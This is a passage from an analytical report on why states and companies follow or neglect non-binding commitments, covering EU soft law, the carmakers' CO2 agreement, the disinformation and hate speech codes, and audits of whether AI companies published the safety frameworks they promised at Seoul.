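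The two figures are compatible because a state can adopt a recommendation late, or adopt it and still implement a binding article incorrectly. Adding a recommended clause also takes little extra work when a ministry already has to draft a bill on the subject. Similarly, a large majority of states went beyond the Whistleblower Directive by protecting reports on matters it did not cover. The figure of over half therefore applies to recommendations that accompany a legal duty, and states may follow recommendations less often when they are issued alone.

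Non-binding acts may also do worse because of the subjects they cover. Zhelyazkova (2023), in *Legislating softly*, used data on all soft and hard instruments the EU adopted between 1967 and 2019 and found that the share of soft ones rises when governments disagree more. This selection effect works in the opposite direction to the one Downs and colleagues described, in which undemanding treaties make compliance look good. If the EU turns to soft law when governments cannot agree, some governments will have disliked the content from the start, and uptake will look bad even if the lack of legal force makes no difference. EU legislators partly correct for this, because past disagreement leads them to use less soft law in areas where compliance has been poor.

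### Nine instruments in Germany

Hartlapp followed nine non-binding EU instruments on different subjects in Germany, keeping the political system constant. She used documents, a keyword search of rulings by the highest courts, and 15 interviews with officials and judges between December 2017 and April 2018. She distinguishes three outcomes: an instrument may have no effect, lead to national guidance or a change in administrative practice, or "harden" into national law or a court ruling.

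| EU instrument | Guidance or practice in Germany | German law or court rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on enforcing financial reporting rules | Circular | None |
| Guidelines on exemptions from short-selling rules | Information sheet | Legislation |
| Guidelines on handling complaints about financial firms | Circular | None |
| Guidelines on pay policies in financial firms | None | Legislation |
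| Guide to social criteria in public procurement | German guide, published before the EU's | None |
| Recommendation on investing in children | None | None |
| Recommendation on pay transparency | Guides for employees and employers | Pay transparency law of 2017 |
| Guidance on the Water Framework Directive | National guidance, translated from the EU's | Court rulings |
| Guidance on the Habitats Directive | Handbook, and routine use in impact assessments | Court rulings |

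Hartlapp concludes that eight of the nine cases had an effect. Seven is a better count, because the German procurement guide came out before the EU's and cannot have been a response to it.

The recommendation on investing in children failed because the government rejected it. Officials knew about it but found it vague. They also disliked the Commission's shift in focus from families to children, as the earlier focus was closer to the German approach. The recommendation was also the only one of the nine in a field where the EU has few powers. Most of the others explained or supplemented a binding law. Hartlapp suggests that this link to binding law may account for some of the high uptake, but a single failure is not enough to test the idea.

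Germany's pay transparency law shows how hard it is to tell what a recommendation caused. In autumn 2013, before the Commission issued its 2014 recommendation, the governing parties had already agreed to legislate on pay, so Germany would probably have passed a law anyway. But the coalition partners argued over the bill for a long time, and they took its definition of "work of equal value" from the recommendation. An interviewee said the law would have looked different without it. The recommendation strengthened one side of a domestic dispute and affected the law's content more than the decision to pass one. It achieved less elsewhere, as most member states still had no such measures years later.

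Courts gave the two environmental guidance documents more weight than their legal status suggests. The Federal Administrative Court referred to them in rulings on large construction projects, including a bridge over the Elbe near Dresden and dredging the river to let bigger ships reach Hamburg. Non-binding guidance can therefore help decide disputes over very large investments. An interviewee from the judiciary said such guidance is difficult to ignore because it is expert and comes from close to the source of the legislation. Citing it may also reassure the EU's Court of Justice that German judges are not resisting EU law.

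Legal uncertainty can also discourage people from following soft law. Officials who award public contracts were wary of applying the social criteria because the guide differed from the binding rules, and an award based on it might get stuck in a legal dispute under those rules. The theories of compliance discussed so far would not directly predict this, because the officials neither objected to the guide's content nor lacked staff.

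The study is good evidence of how soft law can take effect, but weak evidence of how often this happens. It included only fifteen interviews for nine instruments, fewer than two each. All the interviewees had also worked on implementing EU soft law, so they may be more likely than their colleagues to find it useful.

### Comply-or-explain

The four financial instruments in the table are guidelines from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency. Unlike with most soft law, a member state must tell ESMA whether it follows each guideline and, if not, explain why. The Seoul commitments contain a similar rule for companies that change their approach.

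In the earlier formula, comply-or-explain mainly raises the chance of detection. In the example without a legal penalty, keeping the commitment cost 100, and the actor complied only if the chance of detection exceeded about 0.53. A duty to report brings that chance close to 1. The benefit plus the avoided loss of reputation is then about 20 + 150 = 170, which is more than 100, so the actor complies.

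But a duty to explain can make a breach less embarrassing, because the actor can present it as a reasoned choice. If a good explanation halves the loss of reputation to 75, the total is 95, which is less than 100, so the actor will explain instead of complying. Comply-or-explain therefore depends on an audience that doesn't accept every explanation.

The German officials evidently expected such an audience. They compared explaining non-compliance to "being in the pillory", and one said that Germany usually adopts the guidelines word for word. All four guidelines took effect. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, put three of them into circulars or information sheets. The government also amended legislation for the guidelines on short selling and pay, because Germany could not comply with them under its existing laws on these subjects.

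Four successes out of four is better than the three out of five among the other instruments, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If comply-or-explain had no effect, both failures would still fall among the other five instruments 28% of the time. There are also other reasons why these guidelines might have done well:

- The arguments had already taken place. Interviewees described long debates during the drafting, for example over whether the guidelines would fit Germany's two-stage system for enforcing financial reporting rules.
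- The guidelines mostly filled in details of binding EU law, and officials found them useful for that purpose.
- BaFin had been issuing circulars since long before ESMA existed, so adopting a guideline required no new procedure.

Comply-or-explain put pressure on Germany, and financial firms then came under pressure from ordinary supervision. ESMA cannot punish a firm that ignores a guideline, but once Germany has notified ESMA that it complies, firms have to satisfy their national supervisor.

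### Enforcement without legal force

ESMA's reporting duty is one of many enforcement measures in EU soft law. In *EU soft-law*, Ausfelder, Eick and colleagues categorised a large number of soft law instruments and found that they frequently contain such measures, some hard and some soft. An act can therefore be legally non-binding but still have consequences for those who ignore it.

They then tested whether these measures matter to the national civil servants who have to apply the instruments. In a survey experiment, they showed civil servants different versions of a description and compared their answers. The civil servants perceived instruments with enforcement measures as more binding.

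This experimental design can hold an instrument's subject, cost and political support constant. Nearly all other research on EU compliance compares real instruments, and those with a reporting duty also differ from the rest in these respects, as ESMA's guidelines do. However, an experiment measures what officials think of an instrument, which is only the first step towards following it. An official who considers a guideline binding may still lack the staff to apply it or have a minister who opposes it.

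In three case studies accompanying the experiment, soft enforcement measures worked through persuasion or help with management, while hard duties worked by pressuring states. The enforcement, management and persuasion theories may therefore each be right about a different kind of measure. For forecasting, this suggests recording which enforcement measures a commitment contains instead of treating all non-binding commitments alike.

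### Country-specific recommendations

The longest record of how states treat non-binding acts comes from the European Semester, the EU's yearly cycle for coordinating economic policy. Since 2011, the Commission has proposed recommendations for each member state on subjects from pensions to the courts, and the Council has endorsed them, sometimes with changes. The Commission then assesses how far each state has carried them out.

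Researchers convert the five progress grades into numbers. *Policy Recommendations, Institutions and Culture* (Brousseau, 2025) spaces them evenly from 0 (no progress) to 1 (fully implemented), with "limited" progress at 0.25, "some" at 0.5 and "substantial" at 0.75. The grades correspond roughly to steps such as drafting a bill, passing it and putting it into effect. Equal spacing is a simplification, because passing a law may be much harder than drafting one. An average of 0.5 could mean either that a state is halfway through every reform or that it has finished half of them and ignored the rest.

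Bruegel's *Countries are still slow to follow European Union policy recommendations* (2024) finds that implementation of the EU's recommendations was modest at the start and gradually worsened until the pandemic. States followed them no more than they followed those of the OECD, an international organisation with no power over them. The EU's additional measures, yearly assessments and Council endorsement, therefore seem to have done little to improve implementation.

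The rate could have declined even if governments were just as willing to carry out recommendations. Bruegel cites Deroose and Griesse, who argue that states carry out the easier reforms first. The Commission then drops those from its list and repeats many of the others. Suppose it issues 100 recommendations, half of them easy and half hard, and every year states carry out 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. In the first year they implement 40 of the 100. That leaves 20 easy and 40 hard ones, of which they implement 20 in the second year, or 33%. In the third year the rate falls to 28%, although governments have behaved the same way throughout. In practice the Commission also adds new recommendations, which weakens the effect.

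Taxation had the lowest score among the major policy areas for the recommendations of 2022 and 2023, at 0.25 after one year. The business environment scored 0.43 and fiscal policy 0.59. But the averages for fiscal policy combine very different requests, as Bruegel's scores for individual recommendations show:

| Year issued | What the recommendation asked for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Support the economy in 2022 while limiting current spending | 0.83 |
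| 2021 | Return to prudent fiscal policy when conditions allow | 0.67 |
| 2021 | Raise investment | 0.59 |
| 2021 | Give priority to structural fiscal reforms | 0.39 |
| 2022 | Increase green and digital investment, with EU money | 0.73 |
| 2023 | Preserve green and digital investment, with EU money | 0.76 |
| 2022–2023 | Make public finances sustainable in the long term, including pensions | 0.34 |

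The first four rows are the most informative because the same 26 governments received all four recommendations in the same year and the Commission graded them all. The fall in scores from 0.83 to 0.39 therefore cannot be due to differences between countries. The misfit theory can explain the fall, because every government was already supporting its economy during the pandemic. The enforcement theory can explain it too, because the harder requests were more burdensome and carried no penalty. Some of the gap may also come from timing, because a pension reform takes longer than a budget.

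Brousseau's analysis of year-to-year changes suggests that time is only part of the explanation. In almost half of the assessments, a recommendation had the same grade as the year before, and only about 19% showed significant progress. States made most of their progress early and then slowed down, which Brousseau calls a "last mile" effect. A government can introduce a bill easily, but passing and applying it means confronting the people who lose from it. Forecasts of full implementation based on a quick start will therefore often be wrong.

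When a change of government brought a strong shift to the left or right, states were less likely to make significant progress on reforms, but they seldom reversed what the previous government had done. Brousseau suggests that a reversal would damage a government's relations with the EU and its lenders, while a delay does little harm. The pattern also fits Tsebelis's argument that policies which are hard to adopt are also hard to undo.

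Other findings fit the theories less well. Bruegel cites research by Efstathiou and Wolff, which found that before the pandemic, states implemented more if they were better governed, had received fewer recommendations or were under greater pressure from financial markets. The link with market pressure supports the enforcement theory, because lenders imposed a penalty that the EU could not. But states with more fragmented coalitions also implemented more, which is the opposite of what veto player theorists would expect. One possible reason, which the correlations cannot rule out, is that such coalitions were common in countries under market pressure.

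### Tying money to reforms

In 2021 the EU added a financial incentive through the Recovery and Resilience Facility, which ran until 2026 and offered states money for investments and reforms after the pandemic. To qualify, each state had to submit a plan that met eleven requirements, one of which was to address all, or a significant subset, of the challenges in its country-specific recommendations. For 25 of the 27 states, this meant the recommendations of 2019 and 2020.

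Bruegel found that states carried out those recommendations only slightly more fully than earlier ones, even though they now had money to lose. If enforcement works, the improvement should have been larger. One-year scores for fiscal recommendations rose from 0.28 for 2017–2018 to 0.59 for 2022–2023, and those for the business environment rose from 0.35 to 0.43. Scores in all the other major areas changed little or not at all, even for the recommendations of 2019 and 2020. By 2024, after four or five years, the 2019 and 2020 recommendations scored just above 0.5 for business and labour markets and below 0.5 elsewhere.

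The rise in fiscal scores is also poor evidence that the money changed what governments wanted. Many of the new fiscal recommendations were for things states were already doing, or for spending the EU's money on investment. Most of the increase therefore fits the explanation that states chose reforms they already wanted. Where a recommendation required an unpopular reform, as with pensions, the score hardly rose and was still only 0.34.

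Conditional money may still work despite this result, because the condition may have been too weak to test the theory. The Commission gave all 27 plans the highest grade for addressing the recommendations, so the requirement gave states no reason to do more. The European Court of Auditors criticised these assessments, and some plans may have covered the recommendations less well than their grades suggest. Bruegel's scores also stop in 2024, two years before the facility ends, and states may have completed some of the slower reforms since.

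Brousseau is more positive and says the facility strongly encouraged reform. But the study could not separate the effect of the money from those of the pandemic, the economic recovery and the large public subsidies of those years. Before the pandemic, states implemented more recommendations when their economies were growing faster or their debt was rising. Neither relationship was significant from 2020 to 2023, the period in which the facility was introduced.

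A better test would compare states with one another and reforms with one another. If the money mattered, states that received more of it relative to the size of their economies should have improved more. They should also have carried out reforms that no governing party had proposed before 2020. If they mostly completed reforms that were already in party manifestos or coalition agreements, the money probably paid for what they would have done anyway. This check is necessary because a government may plan a reform before the EU recommends it, as Germany's coalition did with its pay transparency law.

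### When nobody is watching from above

The European Integration Fund, which was smaller and older, offers more evidence on what drives governments when the EU has little control. It provided €825 million between 2007 and 2013 to help immigrants from outside the EU settle. The EU had no formal powers over integration policy at the time, and governments had to agree unanimously on the fund's rules, so they kept their obligations light. The EU gave non-binding directions on how to use the money, and each government decided how far to follow them in its spending programme.

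Van Wolleghem (2017), in *Why implement without a tangible threat?*, compared these programmes across countries and years. Governments mainly followed their own preferences, but where the Commission had little oversight, public opinion and organised civil society constrained them. A government that wants to be re-elected has to consider what voters and organised groups care about, even if nobody in Brussels can penalise it. L, the loss of reputation, can therefore matter without a formal monitor, but only if the public is interested in the subject.

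The fund also offered a financial incentive by paying up to 75% of a project's cost, instead of the usual half, if the project followed specific EU priorities. Van Wolleghem found that the incentive did not bring governments' preferences closer to the EU's. This agrees with the evidence from the recovery money, although the sums here were much smaller and the less wealthy states received 75% whether or not their projects followed those priorities.

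States did not fully carry out the programmes they had written, and spent only 82.3% of the money available to them. They had used 92.4% of the European Regional Development Fund, which was much larger and had stricter rules. Average spending ranged from 42% in Malta to about 100% in Finland, and the United Kingdom spent only 55% although it had chosen to take part. *Does administrative capacity matter?* (Van Wolleghem, 2020) used data on 26 states to test whether politics or capacity explained the gap.

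Capacity mattered more. A state with a government effectiveness score one standard deviation higher spent about 10 percentage points more of its allocation, other things being equal. Decentralisation had almost as large an effect, probably because local authorities used the fund to pay for local programmes. In König and Luetgert's data, by contrast, federal states transposed directives later. The same institutions may slow down directives, which give regional authorities more work, and speed up spending from a fund, which gives them money.

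Among the political variables, only conflict within the governing coalition had a significant effect. An increase of one standard deviation in conflict lowered spending by about 4 percentage points. Neither the government's views on integration nor public concern about immigration made a measurable difference, although public opinion had influenced the programmes.

It therefore seems that politics shaped what governments wrote and capacity affected how much of it they carried out. Zhelyazkova and colleagues similarly found that political support alone did not ensure that directives were applied. But the estimate for capacity is fragile, because it falls by more than half and loses statistical significance when the political variables are left out of the model. The amount spent is also a crude measure of practice, since a government can spend its whole allocation on projects that do little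 for integration.

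## How far findings about states apply to companies

EU researchers studied ministries, coalition partners and courts, so applying their findings to AI companies first requires deciding what corresponds to these inside a firm. The table pairs each variable with a company counterpart and a way for outsiders to measure it at least roughly.

| EU variable | Company counterpart | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
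| Veto players | Board, controlling shareholders, large investors, heads of product | Number of people or bodies whose consent a release or a policy change needs, and their stated positions |
| Misfit | Work beyond current practice, delay to a release | Difference between the promise and the company's latest published tests; extra weeks before launch |
| Administrative capacity | Safety staff, computing power for testing, coordination | Staff and computing power assigned to the commitment; number of teams that must cooperate |
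| Monitoring | Outside access, disclosure | Whether outsiders can test a model before release, for how long, and whether they may publish |
| Enforcement | Laws, contracts, customers | Fines in force, contract clauses that repeat the commitment, revenue from customers who insist on it |

The finding about veto players needs the most care when applied to companies, because the effect can reverse. A directive usually requires a state to change its law, so anyone who can block a change is a potential obstacle to compliance. The same is true when a company promises to publish a framework or set up a testing team. But when a company promises not to release a dangerous model, more veto players should make the promise easier to keep. If the head of product, the head of safety and the board must all approve a release, any one of them can block it.

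Companies are also more hierarchical than coalition governments. A chief executive can usually overrule a head of product, while a prime minister who ignores a coalition partner may lose office. Many people inside a company will therefore have influence but no veto.

States had more trouble applying EU directives when more ministers took part in transposing them into national law. This suggests that an estimate of a company's capacity should include the number of teams that have to cooperate as well as the number of staff.

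### Where the parallel fails

States' compliance rates are poor baselines for companies because a government must transpose an EU directive even if it voted against it, while a company chooses which commitments to sign. A company could comply more often than states do by promising only what it already does, or less often by signing for the publicity. Comparisons between easy and hard commitments by the same signatory are more likely to apply to companies. One such comparison found that governments followed easy fiscal recommendations more fully than hard ones.

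A company can also rewrite its commitment. Suppose, as in the earlier example without a legal penalty, that keeping a commitment brings a net loss of 80 and a detected breach brings a reputational loss of 150. If the chance of detection is 0.6, the expected loss from a breach is 90, so the company would keep the commitment if those were its only options. But if it can openly weaken the commitment for a reputational loss of 40, it will do that instead. Better monitoring doesn't help here, because the revision is public. So the EU findings on delay and incorrect transposition apply less well to companies, since they depend on the obligation staying the same while the state falls behind. Findings on veto players still apply, because someone has to approve the revision.

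A company can withdraw from a voluntary code and carry on with its business, but a state can get out of an EU directive only by persuading the other states to repeal it or by leaving the EU. The EU's escalating letters, referrals and fines work partly because states cannot withdraw from a single directive, so their success is weak evidence that similar measures would work on companies, which can leave. This difference matters less for findings about what happens inside an organisation that stays, such as slow progress on the last and hardest steps.

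Companies compete more directly than states do. A company that delays a model by a month may lose customers to a competitor, while a government that transposes a directive early seldom loses citizens to a slower neighbour. How much a company loses by keeping a commitment therefore depends on whether its rivals keep theirs, and if one company abandons a promise, the others have a reason to follow. This makes misfit more important for companies, but it also makes it harder to study each company's record largely on its own, as research on states does.

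Finally, courts cannot enforce a voluntary commitment unless a law or contract gives them that power. The evidence on EU fines is therefore a poor guide to most AI commitments. The research on soft law is more relevant because it shows that reporting duties and public opinion can influence governments without a legal penalty. However, the German case was backed by ordinary financial supervision, which most AI commitments lack.

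The EU has also accepted voluntary commitments from companies, which allows a more direct test. In the three cases below, legislation eventually replaced or absorbed the commitment. These cases may overstate how often such commitments fail, because legislators have less reason to intervene when one succeeds.

### The carmakers' agreement

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA), whose members included Volkswagen, Renault and Fiat, promised to reduce the average CO2 emissions of its new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The average new car in the EU had emitted 186 grams in 1995, so this meant a cut of about 25%. The Japanese and Korean associations later accepted the same target for 2009.

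The commitments were expensive to meet. ACEA called them very ambitious and aimed to fit up to 90% of new cars with efficient direct-injection engines. Monitoring was precise for the industry as a whole, but the terms printed in the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998) barred official reports from revealing how individual companies had done. The Commission made an explicit but vague threat of legislation, saying it would consider a binding law if ACEA did not honour the agreement. ACEA assumed that its promise would take the place of any new regulation of CO2 emissions.

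A collective target gives each company little reason to act if results are not published for each company. If a company with a tenth of the association's sales cuts its own average by 10 grams, the collective average falls by only 1 gram. That company bears the whole cost of the cut, while its rivals share the credit and the public cannot see who contributed.

The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) gives the yearly averages in grams per kilometre, adjusted for a change in the test:

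| Year | European makers | Japanese makers | Korean makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | 179.6 | 184.2 |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 176.6 | 185.5 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 173.7 | 183.5 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 172.0 | 178.7 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | 169.7 | 167.5 |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 166.2 | 166.6 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 161.4 | 164.3 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 159.5 | 161.1 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | 142.6 | 141.8 |

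The European makers made about 73% of the promised cut and missed their target by 12.3 grams. The Japanese and Korean makers came within 3 grams of theirs, but they had an extra year, in which the financial crisis changed what people bought. In 2008 all three groups were almost level.

An interim check in 2003 would have wrongly suggested that ACEA was on track. ACEA had estimated an average of 165–170 grams for that year, and the actual figure was 162.5. It then needed to cut 4.5 grams a year to reach 140 by 2008, but over the next three years it cut less than 1 gram a year. ACEA had predicted the opposite pattern, a slow start followed by faster progress. Such a prediction is convenient for a company because it sets early estimates that are easy to beat and leaves the larger cuts until later.

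People inside the Commission expected the failure. Its monitoring report on the 2004 data called the growing gap "a cause of concern". An unnamed Commission source told Just Auto that the European makers would end up at 145–148 grams, and that this was common knowledge but "politically incorrect to say". Even that forecast was too optimistic. According to *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, the Commission had also regularly delayed its monitoring, and the 2004 data would not appear until late summer 2006.

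Lack of technical ability does not explain the shortfall well. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2007), the average car from European makers became 15% heavier and 28% more powerful after 1995, even as its emissions fell. Much of the improvement in engines therefore went into bigger, faster cars. Buyers wanted such cars, but surveys in Britain and Germany also found that advertised cars emitted far more than the cars people bought. Governments contributed by doing little to tax high emissions, although ACEA had assumed that it could reach its target without new taxes.

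The impact assessment also shows how hard it is for outsiders to measure cost. The Commission asked the industry and others for the total cost of realistic packages of fuel-saving measures, but received figures only for individual technologies. It cited studies which found that advance estimates of compliance costs in the car industry were often too high, sometimes by a factor of two. A forecaster who relies on a company's own estimate of a commitment's cost may therefore overestimate misfit.

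In its *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007), the European Commission concluded that the voluntary agreement "did not succeed" and that legislation was necessary. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for new cars, phased in from 2012 to 2015. It corrected the main weaknesses of the agreement by giving each manufacturer its own target and requiring the Commission to publish each manufacturer's results by name. Until 2018, a manufacturer paid €5 per car for the first gram over its target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company that sold a million cars and missed its target by 4 grams would owe €140 million.

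New cars' average emissions fell by about 2.2 grams of CO2 per kilometre a year between 1995 and 2006. From then until 2015 they fell by about 4.6 grams a year, reaching 119.6 grams, according to the European Commission's *Reported CO2 emissions from new cars continue to fall* (2016). The timing fits the enforcement theory, although the financial crisis and government schemes for scrapping old cars also reduced emissions in 2008 and 2009.

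But these figures come from laboratory tests. The European Court of Auditors' *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars* (2024) found that laboratory emissions fell by 16% between 2009 and 2019, while emissions on the road fell by less than 7%. Manufacturers exploited loopholes in the test, and the gap between laboratory and road emissions grew from 17% in 2009 to about 38% in 2018. They paid only about €20 million in penalties between 2013 and 2019. Naming and fining companies produced almost complete compliance with the laboratory target but a much smaller change in emissions on the road. An AI company whose safety threshold depends on a particular test would have a similar opportunity to exploit loopholes in it.

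### The disinformation code

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation began in 2018 as a set of voluntary standards for online platforms. A stronger 2022 version contained 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures. Signatories choose which of these to accept, and the largest platforms report on them every six months.

The commitments varied widely in cost. A media literacy campaign is cheap compared with giving researchers access to data or working with fact-checkers in every member state. Monitoring relied on the platforms' own reports, which outsiders could read but often could not verify. The threat of law was stronger than for the carmakers, because the Digital Services Act, an EU law passed in 2022, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks and provides for such codes.

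Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, assessed the first reports that five companies published under the 2022 version of the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, in early 2023. They graded the information for each measure from 1 (poor) to 3 (good), and the average was 1.9. Google scored 2.1, Meta and TikTok 2.0, Microsoft 1.9 and Twitter 1.0. Where a measure required figures, some or all of the data were missing or unsuitable in 64% of cases.

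Commitments to support researchers scored lowest, at 1.6, followed by those on fact-checkers, at 1.7. The misfit theory would predict this if giving outsiders access and support is the most burdensome part of the code. Political advertising scored highest, at 2.2, but three of the five companies had opted out of most measures in that section, saying they banned such advertising. A high score can therefore reflect which companies chose to take part, the same selection problem that Downs and colleagues found in treaties.

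These grades measure the quality of the reports, which may be wrong. TikTok reported that fake accounts made up 0.0067% of its monthly users, while Meta estimated about 5% on its own platforms. Mündges and Park considered TikTok's figure implausibly low but did not test it.

Botan and Meyer (2025), in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, came closer to measuring what companies did. They and their colleagues examined what Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok reported on eight commitments for the first half of 2024, and checked the claims against outside sources where they could. Of the 32 ratings, one for each company on each commitment, 4 were high, 16 partial and 12 low. Microsoft was rated low on all eight commitments, although Botan and Meyer noted that its services carry different risks.

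In a survey, 91 media literacy experts, fact-checkers and researchers also rated how useful the platforms' efforts were. They rated TikTok's support for research as poor, although TikTok had a high rating for its reporting on data access. They rated Meta's support for research as excellent, although Meta had only a partial rating for data access. The survey covered more than data access, so the two ratings are not strictly comparable, but the contrast is still a reason not to judge a company's practice by the quality of its documents.

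Twitter left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in May 2023 under its new owner, Elon Musk. Its only report under the 2022 version of the code was mostly empty or irrelevant. Among EU states, a change of government tended to slow reforms but seldom reversed them. A company with one dominant owner has fewer people who can block a reversal, so Tsebelis's theory would predict that its commitments are easier to reverse. One company is too few to test that prediction.

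Other platforms stayed in the code but dropped parts of it. According to the EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), Google's search engine, YouTube and LinkedIn all withdrew from the section on fact-checking. The EFCSN's members are fact-checkers with an interest in these commitments, but the withdrawals are a matter of record. Botan and Meyer had given Google two of their four high ratings for its work on fact-checking. A past record is one of the better guides to how an EU state will behave, but it is a less reliable guide for a company that can withdraw.

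TikTok kept its fact-checking commitments in January 2025 on the condition that other platforms did the same, which is direct evidence that rivals' decisions affect whether a company commits. Counting signatories would have missed these changes, because a company that drops a section of the code remains a signatory. The code still had 40 signatories that month, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*.

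In February 2025 the European Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. Joining remains voluntary, but since 1 July 2025 signatories have had to undergo independent annual audits of whether they keep their commitments. The Commission also uses the code as a benchmark for judging whether platforms reduce risks as the law requires.

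The withdrawals came before the audits began, so companies may have dropped the commitments they did not expect to meet. The withdrawals may also reflect a wider retreat from fact-checking. In early 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, where the Digital Services Act does not apply. It still had one in Europe at the time, which suggests that the law had some influence. In the earlier formula, tying a code to a law raises both the chance of detection and the penalty, but only for companies that remain bound by the commitment.

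Signatories can leave a joint promise unfulfilled long after its deadline without formally withdrawing it. For example, the code's signatories agreed to develop indicators of whether it was reducing disinformation and to publish the first set within nine months. They missed that deadline, and according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission and the board were still asking for the indicators when they endorsed the code in 2025.

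### The hate speech code

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code on illegal hate speech with the Commission on 31 May 2016, and others, including Instagram and TikTok, joined later (Pingen 2021, *6th Evaluation of Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*). The code's most measurable promise was to assess the majority of reports within 24 hours. The companies needed staff to do this, but removing illegal content required less change to their products than opening their data to researchers would have.

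Monitoring was much stronger than for the other two agreements because outsiders tested what the companies did. In each round, organisations across the EU reported content they considered illegal and recorded how the platforms responded. The seventh round, in spring 2022, involved 36 organisations and 3,634 reports. Many of the reports were made through the channels open to ordinary users, and organisations with a "trusted flagger" channel often reported content anonymously first to see whether the response differed. The Commission published results for each company. The code itself carried no fines, although the content was already illegal under national law and the Digital Services Act was forthcoming.

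The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) gives the share of reported content that each company removed:

| Company | 2016 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 28.3% | 87.6% | 70.2% | 69.1% |
| YouTube | 48.5% | 79.7% | 58.8% | 90.4% |
| Twitter | 19.1% | 35.9% | 49.8% | 45.4% |

These rates are an imperfect measure of compliance, because a company may be right to leave some reported content online. Facebook disagreed with the organisations on 15.5% of the reports it received in 2022. The mix of organisations and content also changed from round to round. But a rise from 28% to 88% in four years is too large to dismiss easily, and it happened without any fines under the code.

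The speed of review is a better measure of what the companies promised. They assessed 90.4% of reports within 24 hours in 2020, 81% in 2021 and 64.4% in 2022. Every company the Commission assessed still met its commitment in 2022, including Twitter at 54.3%, because the code required only a majority. A forecast of only whether the companies would keep their promise could have been right every year without predicting the fall of 26 percentage points.

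The decline also limits what one can conclude from the earlier improvement. The Commission used the same method throughout and continued to publish results by company, so weaker monitoring is unlikely to explain the decline. The companies may have found bad results less embarrassing, or given the code less priority as a binding law approached. The Commission has since brought a revised version of the code under the Digital Services Act.

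## Audits of AI companies against their commitments

Organisations that monitored the hate speech code could report illegal posts and count how many the platforms removed. Outsiders cannot test most AI commitments this way, because the work takes place inside the company. Auditors therefore rely mainly on what companies publish about themselves.

Four audits cover different levels of implementation. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, tracked which Seoul signatories published a safety framework by the deadline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded what the frameworks contain. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that companies had done what they promised in 2023 and 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026)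 grades documents and practice together.

| Audit | Level | Companies | Evidence up to | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Publication and some content | 16 | February 2025 | 6 fulfilled the whole promise |
| Stelling and colleagues | Content | 12 | 2025 | Median score of 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | Practice, as companies disclose it | 16 | December 2024 | Average score of 53% |
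| Future of Life Institute | All three | 9 | June 2026 | Highest grade is a C+ |

The scores of 18% for content and 53% for practice use different standards, so they do not show that companies do more than they promise. Stelling and colleagues compare the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, while Wang and colleagues apply what they call a minimum standard to each part of the White House text.

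### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

The deadline was the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. Just over a week later, the Midas Project reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had failed to fulfil at least one component of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, summarises the Midas Project's tracker as showing that six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short.

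Of the twenty companies that have now signed, Stelling and colleagues count twelve with a framework, as METR did, and name six without one.

| Status | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published a document that may not qualify (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.ai, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

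Stelling and colleagues put IBM and Samsung in neither group. IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), published three days before the summit, outlines the company's AI governance and relates it to the Seoul commitments. Samsung's five-page *AI Safety Framework* covers AI that runs on consumer electronics, and its concerns include privacy and reliability. Samsung's *AI Ethics* cites this framework as fulfilling the company's "Seoul AI Business Pledge", a different name from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The number of signatories that published a framework is therefore 12 of 20, or 14 if a document with the right title is enough.

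Ten of the twelve companies with a framework were original signatories. This matches the tracker's total of six full and four partial successes, so these ten had probably all published something by the deadline, though xAI had issued only a draft and did not publish its final version until August 2025. If all ten did, none of the original signatories that missed the deadline altogether has published a framework since. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none on 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

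Most EU member states were late in implementing the Whistleblower Directive, but all of them eventually passed a law. The Seoul signatories did much better at first, but those that missed the deadline still had not complied later. Enforcement theorists would expect this, since no one sends companies letters of formal notice. However, some of these companies may also have decided that the commitments no longer applied to them, because they cover only frontier models.

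All six signatories that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, have published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen. If membership made no difference, all six members would be among the twelve companies with frameworks only about 2% of the time. Nine of the eleven American signatories have a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries. None of the three Chinese signatories has one. Part of the reason may be reliance on government regulation. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised Z.ai, one of the three, for relying on it instead of having its own safety strategy.

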